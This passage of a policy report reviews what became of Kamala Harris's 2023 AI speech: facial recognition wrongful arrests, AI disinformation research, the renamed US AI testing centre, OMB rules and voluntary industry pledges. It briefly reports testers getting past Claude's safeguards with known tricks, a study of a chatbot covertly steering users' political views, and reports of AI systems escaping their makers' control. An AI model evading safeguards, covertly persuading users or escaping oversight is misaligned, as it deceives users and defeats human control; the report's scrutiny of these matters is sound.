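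The error rate also differs between groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. With American police photographs, false matches were most common among Native Americans and also elevated among Black and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men. If the rate in the example above were ten times as high for one group, 10 million photographs of its members would yield 100 innocent candidates instead of ten. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any difference between groups when searching a large database. It is therefore fair to call many systems biased, although usually nobody can show that bias caused a particular false match.

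Once the software has suggested a candidate, detectives should look for independent evidence, such as the suspect's whereabouts, but often they put the candidate's photograph in a line-up instead. The software chose him because he resembles the culprit, and the other people in the line-up look less like the culprit, so the witness tends to choose him too. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, counted at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. They work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several victims.

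In other cases a police officer only compared two pictures and thought they matched. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on it had run a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her, so they could not know how weak the evidence was. Police have also overlooked obvious differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller than the suspect.

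| When the ACLU counted | Known wrongful arrests in the US | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least 7 | Nearly all of those arrested were Black |
| Spring 2026 | 14 | Nine of the arrests took place before Harris's speech |
| June 2026 | 15 | Most of those arrested were Black, but several were white |

The latest figure comes from the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), and the 2024 figure comes from an earlier ACLU statement. A Kentucky case would probably raise the count to 16, since the ACLU's list of states in June did not include Kentucky. These figures are minimums, because suspects do not always learn that police used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require the total numbers of searches and correct arrests.

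"Imprisoned" is the least supported word in Harris's example. It suggests a conviction and a sentence, which fits none of the known cases. "Jailed" would have been accurate. Of the six people whose cases were public when she spoke, the one held longest had spent about ten days in jail. Later reports describe much longer detentions, including one close to her description. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four, spent more than a year in a St Louis jail after his arrest in 2021. His case became widely known only after the speech.

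Long detentions have continued. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, and she spent six months in jail over a crime in North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reported that she is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest, McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026) reported. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) found the same failing in Florida.

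Some authorities have tightened their rules on police use of facial recognition. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions forbid police to use the technology. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a forged cheque. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not settle what the detective did, and it does not bind courts elsewhere.

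### Disinformation

Harris's last example claimed that AI was producing a flood of false content and that, as a result, people could no longer tell fact from fiction. The second claim had some support in a narrow sense. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid asked people to tell photographs of real faces from artificial ones, and participants were right only 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. But voters seldom judge a political claim from one picture with no context, so this does not show that they can no longer tell fact from fiction.

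She could also point to Slovakia's recent election, held on 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the result with a journalist. His party lost. The recording shows deliberate deception, but it doesn't show that the deception changed the outcome, since many other things affected the vote.

The 2024 elections were a larger test. In January, a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million and confirmed that the existing law on robocalls covers AI voices. A state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

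Such incidents made up a small part of the false content that year. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content was less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see only some of what circulates. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. They argued that people could have made content similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI.

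In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Stockwell and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, though they said there was too little data to be sure. Their finding is evidence against a large effect on voters, but a small effect would be very hard to detect and cannot be ruled out.

Later experiments show that AI can change people's minds in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These findings concern persuasion, which does not have to involve false claims.

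Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to deliberate deception in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Concealment seems to have removed most of the chatbot's influence, at least on this policy. The result is reassuring about hidden bias in everyday assistants, but less so about a campaign that can get voters to argue with a chatbot.

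Ordinary error may be a more common problem than disinformation. Before the 2026 midterm elections, 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The errors were not deliberate, but a wrong deadline can still keep someone from voting. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that commissioned the test reported comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

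## What became of the announcements

The US AI Safety Institute and the rules for federal agencies outlasted the 2023 executive order, but the Trump administration changed the institute's mission and rewrote the rules. The smaller announcements are harder to follow. Congress has mostly not acted on Harris's call for legislation.

### The AI Safety Institute

Under the fact sheet, the institute would work on both catastrophic threats and present harms. Its staff would evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, partly through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They would also write technical guidance on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. The White House intended this guidance for regulators, who would decide whether to make or enforce rules. The institute had no power to make or enforce rules itself, so it could test an unreleased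 model only if the developer agreed.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing by the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model. The American testers also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks.

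The institute did much less about present harms. In November 2024 NIST published a report on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, which also covered sexual deepfakes. The institute does not appear to have issued comparable guidance on algorithmic discrimination. Even under Biden, its best-known work was closer to Sunak's agenda than to the wider one Harris argued for in London.

The institute was short of money throughout. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the same annual figure in November 2026 and put it at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) compared it with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. That comparison is rough, since the drug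 regulator must approve products and the institute does not, but $10 million is very little for testing models from several of the world's richest companies.

### Two new names, one new remit

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the order's requirement that developers submit safety test results, one of the measures Harris had highlighted in her speech. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule. The AI Safety Institute continued to operate because Commerce had set it up inside NIST and did not need the order to run it.

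In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its list of tasks no longer included discrimination, watermarking or privacy.

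By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its earlier agreements. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The centre published far fewer than 40 reports, many of them on Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026.

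Trump signed another executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave the centre a smaller part in the government's plans. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies designing the process only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and nothing in the order may be read as authorising a licensing requirement.

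A week later, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. ABC News overstated this by saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after Hsiao's article. NIST is also inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. The centre still publishes methods and some results, but outsiders can no longer count on seeing its findings about the strongest American models.

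On 29 September 2026, Trump issued an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. NIST's *Super intelligence* identifies it as Executive Order 14434 and explains that NIST is updating its communications to match. The centre then took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported the change in November, but Reuters had already used the name on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

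The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms the present name and lists six tasks that are almost word for word those Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2026 renaming therefore changed little except the wording, unlike the 2025 one, which came with different work. The State Department made a similar distinction when it ordered staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and job titles but to leave legal language and historical records alone, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*.

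The page mentions voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations, but lists no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company.

The centre has also lost some of its distance from the White House. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to one of its offices informally.

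Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, and secrecy makes it hard to find out. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the new testing process remained confidential. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the process to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

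### Rules for the government's own AI

OMB published its draft on the day of the speech and took comments until 5 December 2023, receiving just over 200 written submissions (OMB, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, 2024). It issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The final version was based on two acts of Congress as well as Biden's executive order, so it did not lapse when Trump revoked the order.

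On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered OMB to revise its earlier AI memorandum, as Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) describes. The replacement, M-25-21, is dated 3 April 2025. Its title, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), reflects a new emphasis on speed. OMB does not appear to have replaced it as of December 2026.

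To see the practical differences, suppose a federal agency uses software to review people on disability benefits. The software rates one man as fit for work, and an official stops his payments because of that rating.

| | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting | Rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Impact assessment | Yes, before use | Yes, before use | Yes, including effects on civil rights and privacy |
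| Testing | In realistic conditions, plus an independent evaluation | In realistic conditions, plus an independent evaluation | Before deployment, plus an independent review |
| Discrimination | The agency must look for it and reduce it | The agency must look for it and reduce it | No separate duty |
| Notice | The agency tells him that AI influenced the decision | The agency tells him that AI influenced the decision | No duty to tell him |
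| Appeal | Human review and a remedy | Human review and a remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Waivers | Allowed, with a report to OMB | Allowed, with a report to OMB | Allowed, with public disclosure |
| Deadline | August 2024 | December 2024 | April 2026 |

More of the Biden version survived than one might expect, given that Trump revoked the order behind it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the 2025 memorandum explicitly requires agencies to disclose waivers. Mondaq's *OMB Releases Artificial Intelligence Memorandum to Federal Agencies* lists impact assessments, testing, monitoring and operator training among the duties in the 2023 draft, and all of these remain in some form.

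For the man in the example, the most serious loss is probably notice that the agency uses the software. Other laws already require the agency to tell him that his payments are stopping and to let him appeal. But if he doesn't know about the software, he may argue about his medical records and never question the rating. The missing duty on discrimination also matters, because only the agency has the data to check whether the software makes more mistakes with people like him.

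Agencies can also avoid most of the duties by classifying a system differently. Under both final versions, the duties on rights apply when the software's output is a principal basis for a decision. If the official in the example reads the whole file and treats the rating as one item among many, the agency could argue that the rules don't cover its software. Similarly, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in* (2026). Whether such software merely supports a decision depends on how people use it, which was also the difficulty with the insurers' predictions of how long patients would need care.

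The 2025 memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. Biometric identification, which includes facial recognition, is still on the list, but FedScoop found that earlier entries on election integrity and on copying a person's voice or likeness without consent were no longer there. Those two entries were the closest the federal rules came to covering Harris's examples of disinformation and deepfakes. Agencies must still treat such a use as high-impact if it meets the general definition.

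OMB's instructions bind only federal agencies. None of the versions would have helped the senior in Harris's speech if a private insurer had cut off his care, and none would have governed the state software behind the loss of Medicaid coverage in Tennessee.

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI, but these are a poor guide to compliance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined in 2023. For 2024, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety, which is roughly how many fell under the rules. OMB gave many of those systems up to a year longer to comply, so the 2024 inventories don't show how many met the requirements.

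OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to list each high-impact use separately in their 2025 inventories, but for some ordinary commercial software they only had to certify that they used it. Each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact, and the inventory would not show whether an agency had wrongly classed a benefits system as low-risk.

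OMB's later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require language model suppliers to follow the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles". Agencies must also let their staff report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. It covers only the text that language models produce, so it adds no protection for people whose benefits depend on a score from an AI system.

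### Military AI and the foundations

The American declaration on military AI commits the countries that join it to legal review, testing and proper training, but it is not binding. Thirty other countries had joined by Harris's count, or 31 by the fact sheet's. By late November 2024 the State Department listed 58 countries, including the United States. China and Russia were not among them, which limits what the declaration can do about an arms race. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from it, but in February 2026 the United States declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

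The ten foundations' $200 million is harder to trace. The fact sheet said they "have collectively committed" the money to work on Harris's priorities, but gave no deadline, no share for each foundation and no clear indication of how much of the money was new. Each foundation publishes its own grants, but no combined account of the $200 million seems to exist, so it is hard to check whether they spent it as promised. The foundations also planned to coordinate their giving, and in October 2025 six of the ten, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, joined four others in Humanity AI, a $500 million programme planned to run for five years.

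### From one voluntary pledge to another

In London, Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments a minimum baseline. Almost three years later, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump announced another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to use internal controls to make their systems behave as intended, and to fix problems promptly when they do not. They also promised to work with outside auditors, who check that these controls work and that models do not break into other systems, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

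The 2026 accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments, which included research on bias and privacy and ways to mark AI-generated content. The terms TechSpot reported include nothing similar, but they deal directly with loss of control and give outside auditors a regular role. The internal and external security tests that companies promised in 2023 would check a model at one point, before release, but not the company's controls over time.

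Neither agreement has legal force. Trump called his "morally binding", but TechSpot found no stated penalty for breaking it. Companies also appear free to choose their own auditors and keep the results private. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to go easy on it, and outsiders can't tell if the results are unpublished. ABC News reported that the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord. The administration did set up a Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to carry out the accord with six leading developers. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards.

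Congress has passed no general law on AI safety since Harris asked it to act swiftly. It did pass the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images, one of her four examples. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states, for ten years, from regulating AI.

By late 2026 members of both houses were proposing much stronger measures than Harris had asked for in London. Kornbluh, who supports regulation, listed several at the end of November. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require the biggest AI companies to have a reliable way to shut down their most powerful systems. Another bill, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make companies report safety incidents and make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. It would also have government-assigned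 testers check models before release.

Government-assigned testers would fix the main weakness of the September accord, which lets companies pick their own examiners. Liability for foreseeable injuries might also help some of the people in Harris's examples, depending on how courts interpret it. These were still proposals when Kornbluh wrote, and a bill would normally need the signature of a president who, by Kornbluh's account, had said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.
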